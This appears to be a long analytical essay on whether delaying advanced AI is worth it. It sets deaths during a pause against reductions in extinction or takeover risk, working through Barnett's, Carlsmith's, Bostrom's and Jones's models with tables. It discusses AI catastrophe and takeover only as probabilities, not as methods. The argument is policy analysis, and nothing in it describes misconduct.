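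Pierson met Amodei at Stanford when she was 20 and he was working on early tests for cancer. He became her mentor and helped her prepare for the scholarship that paid for her doctorate. She now hopes progress towards the AI he predicts will be slower.

Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon, "certainly not enough to bet my life on it." AI can play chess against itself endlessly, she argues, but researchers have limited data on cancer and can't experiment freely on patients. She also thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have. Her doctoral students, who used to write code to analyse medical data, can now describe their ideas in plain English and leave the coding to AI.

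Her other reason is that institutions aren't ready for what more powerful AI would do outside medicine. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier that month. Anthropic was worried about biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. A few days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. According to a summary in AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would accept a longer wait for medical advances if it gave society more time to deal with problems such as inequality, surveillance and warfare.

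Marc Andreessen claims that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. If he is right, one of those lives could be that of a woman who wants AI to slow down. She describes her operation, her mother's illness and her own odds, so she can't have overlooked the victims of delay, and she still wants slower progress.

Pierson's essay is a less decisive test than its title suggests. She doubts that faster AI would bring a cure in time for her, so by her own estimate she gives up little by waiting. She also says she would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result. A better test would be the view of someone who expected a cure within five years, expected to need it, and still wanted to wait.

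Amodei, who survived cancer and expects cures within a decade, comes closer to that description, and he also wants slower progress. But neither he nor Pierson can consent for other patients. Another woman with Pierson's mutation might think a cure is near, care less about the dangers and want AI to go as fast as possible. Pierson would have to convince her that the cure is further away than she thinks, or that the danger is greater.

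## Deaths during a delay set against a lower risk of catastrophe

If AI is delayed, some people die because a cure comes late, and others live because the extra time made an AI catastrophe less likely. Whether the delay does more harm than good depends partly on the size of each group. The simplest comparison sets the expected number of deaths caused against the expected number prevented, treats all deaths as equally bad, and includes only people alive today.

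### The break-even point

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, 0.76% of people would die because of a one-year delay. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.76 percentage points, because that saves the same number of lives on average. On these assumptions, a one-year delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% saves more people than it loses, but cutting the risk only to 9.5% isn't enough.

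The figure falls if AI would prevent only some deaths, or if only part of the delay reaches patients:

break-even reduction = 0.76 points × *p* × *r*

As before, *p* is the pass-through and *r* is the share of deaths that AI would have prevented.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Pass-through 1 | Pass-through 0.5 | Pass-through 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
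| A tenth | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If each is one half, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.19 percentage points, or about one chance in 530. That reduction is still equivalent to more than 15 million lives.

The danger of AI itself also lowers the break-even point, because AI might kill patients it would otherwise have cured. If AI launched today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the patients who died during a delay would have had the same chance of dying anyway. The break-even point at the top of the table would then fall by a fifth, to 0.61 points. But a catastrophe might leave survivors. If it killed half of humanity on average, a delay would have to lower its probability by twice as much to save the same number of people.

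### Barnett's calculation

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI to go faster, made such a calculation in an online debate. He assumed a 2% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and supposed that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he considered optimistic. He also assumed an average of 68 million deaths a year, since the yearly toll is rising and may reach 74 million in 2035. That comes to 680 million deaths over ten years, or 8.3% of the world's population. On these assumptions, a pause would spare the average person a 1% risk of death from AI but expose them to an 8.3% risk of death from ageing.

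Barnett added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would fail the test. Two years of deaths come to 136 million people, or 1.7% of the world's population, which is still more than 1%.

Barnett describes the 8.3% as deaths from ageing, but it includes deaths from every cause, including malaria and car crashes. He also assumes that AI would be ready to prevent all of these deaths from the first day of the pause, which means setting both *p* and *r* to 1. If both were one half, the ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of 2.1% of people and still fail, but the two-year pause would lead to the deaths of only 0.4% and pass easily.

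His starting risk matters just as much. He chose 2% because his opponent had once written that even a 1% risk from AI justified making it a priority. But halving a 2% risk saves at most 1% of people, however quickly it happens. Halving a 20% risk would save 10%, more than the 8.3% that would be lost to Barnett's ten-year pause. The next table shows how many percentage points a year a pause gains if it halves the risk.

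| Risk before the pause | Halved in 2 years | Halved in 5 years | Halved in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 points a year | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Every pause in the top row falls short of 0.76 points a year. Nearly all the others clear it.

Barnett's opponent accepted much of his logic, agreeing that a year's pause does more harm than good if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by less than about one percentage point and future lives are given no weight. But the opponent expected a year's pause to lower the risk by notably more than that.

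They also argued about how much a young person would gain from early AI. Barnett pointed out that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45. His opponent, who was in their mid-twenties, asked an AI research tool for a personal estimate and got 1.5% to 3%. Chronic illness made up only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of that, and accidents and suicide accounted for most of the rest. AI might prevent some of those deaths too, but how many is harder to estimate. For this person, *r* could be as low as a third.

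Another critic of Barnett raised cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. This critic thought very cheap cryonics might save a life for a twentieth of what it costs now, and so might protect people alive today more cheaply than hurrying AI would, but doubted that it makes much difference to the case for or against a pause. The arithmetic supports that doubt. Even if everyone signed up and half could be revived, the break-even point would only halve, to 0.38 points. If the chance of revival were 5%, it would fall to 0.72.

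### What a year of delay buys

The critic who raised cryonics also objected that Barnett seemed to be imagining decades of delay for a tiny gain in safety. The critic thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could cut the risk by half or more, because people would do far more safety work before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

Barnett replied that this was probably their core disagreement. He doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, and he admitted that he had said little to justify that view.

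They also disagreed about values. Barnett thought common-sense values would justify accepting a risk of extinction closer to 1% than to 0.1% in exchange for getting AI a year sooner. He pointed to how much people spend on healthcare and how little on preventing extinction. The critic thought 0.1% was closer to right, since most people care more about children growing up than about old people living longer. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept even 0.1%, and suggested 0.01%.

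These answers differ by a factor of a hundred, but the difference may not matter. If a five-year pause would halve a 20% risk, it lowers the risk by two percentage points a year and is worthwhile even at Barnett's rate. If each year lowers the risk by only 0.001 points, the pause isn't worthwhile even at the most cautious rate anyone suggested. People who disagree about values could therefore agree about a pause if they knew how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk.

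Nobody knows how many percentage points a year of delay would take off the risk of catastrophe. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two but gives no figure. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) recalls that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%. If two more years would halve a 20% risk, each year would cut it by five points, more than six times the highest break-even figure.

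Lifland is more pessimistic. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, and he doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. Larsen and Dean likewise think the one-year delay from their proposed cap on computing power would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

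A year of delay can be well worth having without being enough to finish the safety research, if nobody knows how much work remains, so this doesn't necessarily support Barnett. Suppose AI launched today has a 20% chance of killing everyone because some piece of safety research is missing, and finding it could take anything up to 20 years, with every length of time equally likely. Each year of delay then removes one percentage point of risk, a twentieth of the total, which is above the break-even figure of 0.76. If the work could take up to 40 years, each year removes only half a point. That would be too little if AI would end all deaths at once, but more than enough if *p* and *r* are both one half.

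The pessimists would find a short pause harder to defend if they were sure the work needed ten years. A one-year pause with nothing to follow it would then save nobody from AI, and patients would have waited for no reason.

### How long a pause could last

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives a fuller account of the benefits and costs in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that a wiser and better coordinated world would probably slow AI a good deal.

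By Carlsmith's estimate, a delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The upper part of that range reflects individual deaths, which he puts at 0.75% of people a year. The lower part reflects humanity's survival, which he assumes other dangers have about a 0.1% chance of ending each year. He thinks it would be "quite easy" for safety work to reduce the risk by more than this for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades. This is his judgement, not a measurement, but it requires much less progress from safety research than Amodei hopes for.

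He also criticises fellow supporters of a pause who say it should continue until someone can prove AI safe, or until nearly all scientists agree that it is. By then a further year might remove very little risk, while people would still be dying of diseases that AI could cure.

How much a year of delay lowers the risk also depends on who does the safety work. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of it because he thinks human researchers are too few and too slow, so a pause would have to leave those systems running. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers can solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. If AI would otherwise have ended all deaths, more than 7% of people now alive would die because of a ten-year delay, and the safety gains might come only at the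 end.

A pause that long might not hold anyway. Governments can watch the small number of companies that make advanced chips and the equipment for them, but stopping researchers from finding better algorithms is much harder. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again.

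Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably delay dangerous AI by at least a few years, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for safety research.

But Carlsmith's main worries are political, and the break-even calculation leaves them out. Countries that don't trust one another might hand control of AI to a single project or a single dominant government. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Reliably catching secret research on algorithms could require surveillance that he finds extremely scary. If these effects made some other catastrophe half a percentage point more likely, a pause would have to reduce AI risk by an extra half point to break even. He still thinks people should put serious effort into making restraint possible.

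### Anthropic's six weeks

The arithmetic applies to a real delay, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections, gives about 173,000 deaths a day. At that rate, 7.3 million people will die during the six weeks whatever Anthropic does.

A critic could still use 7.3 million as the maximum number of deaths the postponement might later cause, if it made every future benefit of AI six weeks late. But on Lifland's median estimate, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the most useful capabilities are delayed by the same amount, the maximum falls by at least 93%, to between 350,000 and 520,000 deaths, before accounting for clinical trials or how many deaths AI could prevent. Even a full week's delay would bring the maximum to only 1.2 million.

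A postponement of two or three days has to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.004 to 0.006 percentage points to break even, or one chance in 24,000 to one in 16,000. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would only have to believe that the postponement lowers it to about 19.995%.

Anthropic is using the delay mainly to protect its model from theft and to improve the model's alignment. This might well reduce the risk of catastrophe enough to outweigh the deaths during the delay, though nobody can measure such a small change in risk. If a rival builds dangerous AI first, Anthropic's extra care may protect no one, but patients may not have to wait for Anthropic's model either.

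Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend these weeks on the later stages of training anyway. If so, patients have lost nothing by it, and it has gained less safety than it seems to have. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

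The 60-day waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would have to lower the risk of extinction by much more to break even. Gould and Bostock expect it to cause a 126-day delay, which at the ceiling would mean 22 million deaths. To offset them, the rule would have to lower the risk by about 0.27 percentage points.

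## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom looks for the best launch date, whereas a break-even calculation can help people decide whether a particular delay is worthwhile. He counts years of life rather than deaths, and he focuses on people who already exist, which is known as a person-affecting view. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

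Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. The patient's best choice depends on how likely she is to die in surgery, how long and how well she would live afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available next year. Each of these factors has a counterpart in his model.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average living person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stay there. At a constant risk, average remaining life is one divided by the yearly risk, or about 1,400 years.

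Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

Bostrom denies that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. After he posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, a reader objected to a footnote in which *x* can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years is as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader thought most people would find the first option horrible, and argued that the second is worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children.

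Bostrom replied that calling 97% "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Some people also care about how unequal the resulting lives would be. These are good replies, but they rely on moral considerations that the simple model leaves out.

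### The timing rule

People can also launch superintelligence later, once safety research has made it less dangerous. Let *P* be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch, and *m*₁ the yearly death rate after a successful one.

If people wait another year, the average person gets to live that year before facing the danger, which is worth one year of life. Safety work also lowers *P*, and each percentage point is worth 14 years, or 1% of 1,400. On the other hand, the person may die of ordinary causes during the year and miss a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is better if:

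(yearly fall in *P*) / *m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *P*) / *m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ gives the rule:

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

This is very close to Binder's condition, with ordinary deaths in place of the background hazard.

Bostrom sets the annual risk of death at 1/40 before superintelligence (*m*₀) and 1/1,400 after it (*m*₁). Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk of a fatal launch each year, so that a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year. At 20%, waiting a year is barely worthwhile. It adds about 29 years of expected life (28 from the safer launch, plus the year itself) but loses 28 because people may die before the launch. At 15%, waiting adds 22 years and loses about 30, so launching is better.

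The exact calculation treats risk as falling continuously. A yearly fall of 10% corresponds to a continuous rate of *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

With these numbers *P*\* is 18.6%. Falling to that level takes about 8 months from 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. Both answers match the paper's own table, part of which appears here:

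| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait longest when safety research makes moderate progress. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

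The table also includes some alarming recommendations. If launching carries a 50% risk of killing everyone and safety work removes only 1% of that risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If safety research makes no progress, launching is best even at a 95% risk. These results follow from counting only the lives of existing people, who would otherwise all die within a century or so.

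A reader who rebuilt the model found one error in the original table. If the risk is 95% and safety work removes 1% of it each year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the values in the model more realistic. The next table adds these changes one at a time, with safety work still removing 10% of the risk each year.

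| Version | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make life after the launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Also add risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year now. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times as much. People therefore have much less to gain from the launch and should be less willing to risk the years they already have.

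If life after the launch would be much better, people have more reason to hurry. Bostrom measures this in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which weight each year by how good the person's life is. When the improvement is large, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. For a 50% risk, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if the quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if the quality doubles.

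Even a huge improvement in quality of life doesn't always justify launching immediately. If life became ten times as good, people facing a 50% risk should still wait 4.1 years, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life.

Risk aversion matters because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life rises with QALYs to the power 0.74, a typical result in studies of how people value length of life. Doubling someone's QALYs then makes their life only 1.67 times as valuable, so they would need about a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. Even with this mild risk aversion, people who start with a 50% risk (the last row of the table) launch when the chance of killing everyone is 20.6%.

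### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the model so far, safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again later, as they run out of easier problems.

In one scenario AGI already exists but nobody has deployed it widely. For the first 0.3 years, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the rate drops to 5%. By then a 20% risk has fallen to about 10%, and a 50% risk to about 26%.

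In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work before it arrives removes only 5% of the risk a year. If people could choose when to build AGI, and the risk started at 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

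Bostrom's advice depends on safety research going much faster after AGI exists than before. He gives plausible reasons to expect this, but the rates are assumptions. He also assumes that people who rush to build AGI can use the burst of faster research just as effectively as people who spent five years preparing for it. If researchers need those years to build good tests and secure computers, hurrying would waste some of the most valuable research time.

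The plan also requires developers to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could hardly pause for 1.3 years unless they paused too.

Testing can help people decide when to end the pause. In this version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new AGI is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test it each time safety work has removed another 20% of the risk, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. A system with a 50% risk passes half the time, so one pass is little evidence that it is safe. Repeated failures strongly suggest that it is dangerous.

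People should then launch when the test results are good enough, not on a date fixed in advance. In the scenario where AGI already exists, they launch after an average of 1.4 years if its initial risk was 1%, and after 8.9 years if it was 99%. Averaged over all seven possible levels of initial risk, testing delays the launch from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work instead removes 10% of the risk a year in the long middle stage, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Expected utility rises in both cases because people launch sooner mainly when the system looks safe.

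The best length of pause also depends on how the death rate could change before launch. If it doubled because early AGI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause for a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under 7 months. If medicine had already lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a 1.5% discount rate. Bostrom also imagines people learning that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same chance of dying as over ten years at today's rates.

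One reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is, even though a breakthrough would change the answer so much. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said technical progress has been slow. He hopes AI short of superintelligence could speed up that progress, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

### How a pause could backfire

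Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. If it came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no disaster followed, the public might stop listening to warnings. Badly written rules could burden researchers with paperwork and delay useful products without making AI safer.

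An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Under a treaty, some countries might cheat, and others might threaten war because they suspected cheating. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and later use it for other purposes. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended, and people would have had no practice living with the intermediate models.

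He also worries that campaigning for a pause could polarise opinion so much that governments couldn't pass sensible safety laws, or drive some campaigners to violence. AI companies might respond by playing down the danger and sidelining the researchers who warn about it. But he accepts that even a failed campaign might do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and a strict worldwide ban might never end, since nobody would be left to continue development. He sees some promise in a limited deal between the US and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, while inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle.

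A reader who supports a global pause objected that several of these dangers apply only to a pause that fails. For example, algorithms wouldn't advance rapidly if the pause also covered research on them. The objection is fair, but governments can't be sure of getting the pause they intended. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these problems, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

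### More deaths than really occur

The model's annual death rate of 2.5% is far too high for the next few decades. The true rate is about 0.76%. At 2.5%, about 560,000 people would die each day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites.

Bostrom uses a constant annual death rate of 2.5% because it gives people another 40 years of life on average. But real death rates aren't constant. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now, whereas at a constant 2.5% more than a fifth of them would die within ten years. A constant 0.76% is too low, because it would give the average person about 130 more years.

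The world's death rate stays fairly low partly because babies keep joining the population. A fixed group, such as everyone alive today, only gets older, so its death rate rises. If that rate starts at 0.76% and grows by about 3.7% a year, the group's average remaining life is again 40 years. The timing rule still applies, with the rising rate in place of *m*₀. The next table shows the recalculated best wait, assuming no discounting and that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

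| Death rate before the launch | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2.5%, as in the paper | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Constant 0.76% | 11.3 years | 20 years |
| 0.76%, rising as people age | 8.3 years | 14.9 years |

For a 20% risk, the wait grows from 8 months to more than 8 years under the more realistic death rate. Fewer people die in the early years, so existing people lose less by waiting.

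The correction is smaller if people are impatient for other reasons. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, it lengthens the best wait from none to about 2.2 years for a 20% risk, and from 6.7 years to about 10 for a 50% risk.

Neither the paper nor the readers' comments on it mention the gap between 2.5% and 0.76%. Bostrom says that he assumes a constant death rate, and he tests the effect of a sudden change in that rate when AGI arrives, but not the effect of ageing. The reader who found the error in his table kept the 2.5% figure.

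The low death rate also helps answer another reader's worry that the launch would never come. With the paper's constant rate, the best remaining wait gets shorter as time passes because the risk falls. After one year, a 50% risk is down to 45%, and the best remaining wait is 8.4 years instead of 9.4. The reader had thought that a best wait of three years would still be three years a year later, because the model includes only people alive at the time. If the group does change as babies are born, so that its death rate stays at 0.76%, the launch moves back to the dates in the middle row of the table, but it still happens.

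### Rejuvenation for everyone, at once

Bostrom also assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to 0.07% a year on the day of the launch. That is far too quick, given his own doubts about how soon new treatments can reach patients, but correcting it hardly changes the best launch date. With his other assumptions and a 20% risk, moving rejuvenation to ten years after the launch lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 9. Slow trials don't lower the pass-through unless treatments have to queue for them.

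The best wait depends more on how well the treatment works and who gets it. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the best wait for a 20% risk is almost 11 years. If AI brings full rejuvenation but only a tenth of people ever receive it, the best wait is 2.8 years.

By contrast, it matters little whether rejuvenation gives people 1,400 years or a billion. One reader thought the larger number would lead to an immediate launch in all but extreme cases, and that Bostrom had picked 1,400 arbitrarily. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate how much risk people could accept and still expect to live longer. He added that his later models, with discounting and risk aversion, don't always lead to an immediate launch in such cases, even if people could live for a billion years. Even in the simple model, with unlimited lifespans and safety work that removes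 10% of the risk each year, the best wait is about 5 months for a 20% risk and about 9 years for a 50% risk.

### What the model leaves out

Häggström was shocked to see Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the danger of human extinction, publish a case for moving quickly. He objects that the model measures people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks that if you asked people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find the question crazy. He considers it paternalism to overrule them for their own good. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

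Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point on LessWrong. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He argued that in a real operation, the patient's wishes would count. Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help her make it. He agreed that caring about children is a reason to wait, but said that caring about elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better.

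This answers the charge that Bostrom wants to decide for everyone, but billions of patients would still have to share one operation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, attacked the person-affecting view itself, calling it deeply sociopathic to care only about existing people and be indifferent to human extinction. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The now-or-never version of the model does favor launching with only a 3% chance of success.

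Bostrom answered that voters and governments care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much about foreigners alive today. He thinks the person-affecting view may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which rival ethical theories share power, but he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. His earlier papers mostly worked out what follows if future people also count, and he sees value in exploring both positions.

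Bostrom can reasonably explore a view without holding it, but he doesn't always make clear that he is doing so. Habryka complained that the paper calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only from one moral point of view. Häggström suspects a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom did warn at the top of the forum version that the best launch date, all things considered, also depends on important factors he had left out. The paper's abstract says that he takes a person-affecting stance but has no such warning about future generations.

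The reader who rebuilt the model measured how much this choice of values matters. In the case with a 20% risk, people who launch after 8 months can expect to live about 1,120 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they would wait 11 years, still expect to live about 1,008 more, and cut the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. So even under Bostrom's assumptions, a small amount of concern for future generations justifies a much longer delay.

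Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. The people who control superintelligence might use it to enslave everyone else, perhaps for centuries. The model leaves out such outcomes, and including them would make an early launch less attractive unless waiting made them more likely.

Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper's slogans to support faster AI and forget its conditions. Bostrom thought this was plausible, and said that staying "on message" wasn't his strength. In November 2026 he gave an interview to Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Later that month IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported that he thought advanced AI could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years. The article described the estimate as theoretical,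 but its headline gave the figure of 1,400 years and left out the risk of extinction.

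## How economists weigh income and longer life against extinction risk

Bostrom's thresholds are high because he assumes AI could add centuries to people's lives. Economists who study the same gamble usually start with income, and they often accept much less risk. Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. How much risk is worth taking therefore depends on whether AI would bring higher incomes or longer lives.

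### What extra income is worth

An extra $10,000 a year would transform the life of someone who earns $5,000, but someone who earns $5 million would hardly notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and a standard way to write it is:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

Here *u* is utility, or how good a year of someone's life is, and *c* is consumption, the value of the goods and services they use that year. The curvature, *γ*, sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. (If *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + ln *c*.) Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* sets how much better it is to be alive.

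Economists choose *ū* by looking at what people pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a measure that will save one of them on average. Together they pay $10 million to prevent one death, and this amount is called the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people pay to reduce a small risk, not what they would accept in exchange for dying. US government agencies use about $10 million when they write safety rules. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption of roughly $40,000.

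The next table sets today's average consumption at 1 and chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Consumption | Utility if *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

Utility has a ceiling whenever *γ* is above 1. If *γ* is 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Someone with 40 years left at today's income has 240 units of utility ahead of her. Unlimited wealth would raise that to 280, while another 40 years at today's income would raise it to 480. If she doesn't discount future years, she should accept a risk of death of up to 14% for the wealth and up to 50% for the extra years.

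### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Charles Jones of Stanford applied this reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simpler of his two models, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that the AI kills everyone. When they switch it off, consumption stays where it is. Jones says he made up the two risk levels he tries, 1% and 2%, to see what the answer depends on.

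People should keep the AI running as long as:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption < yearly growth / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. A year of life is worth 6 today, which is less than 10, so people should start. That value rises as they get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
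|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature.

Rich and poor people would disagree about this gamble. If *γ* is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of her own consumption, so she would accept the 2% risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of her own consumption, so she would refuse even the 1% risk.

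### What changes if people live longer

In the second model, people decide once whether to use AI, and all the risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes unlimited. Jones also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

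| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

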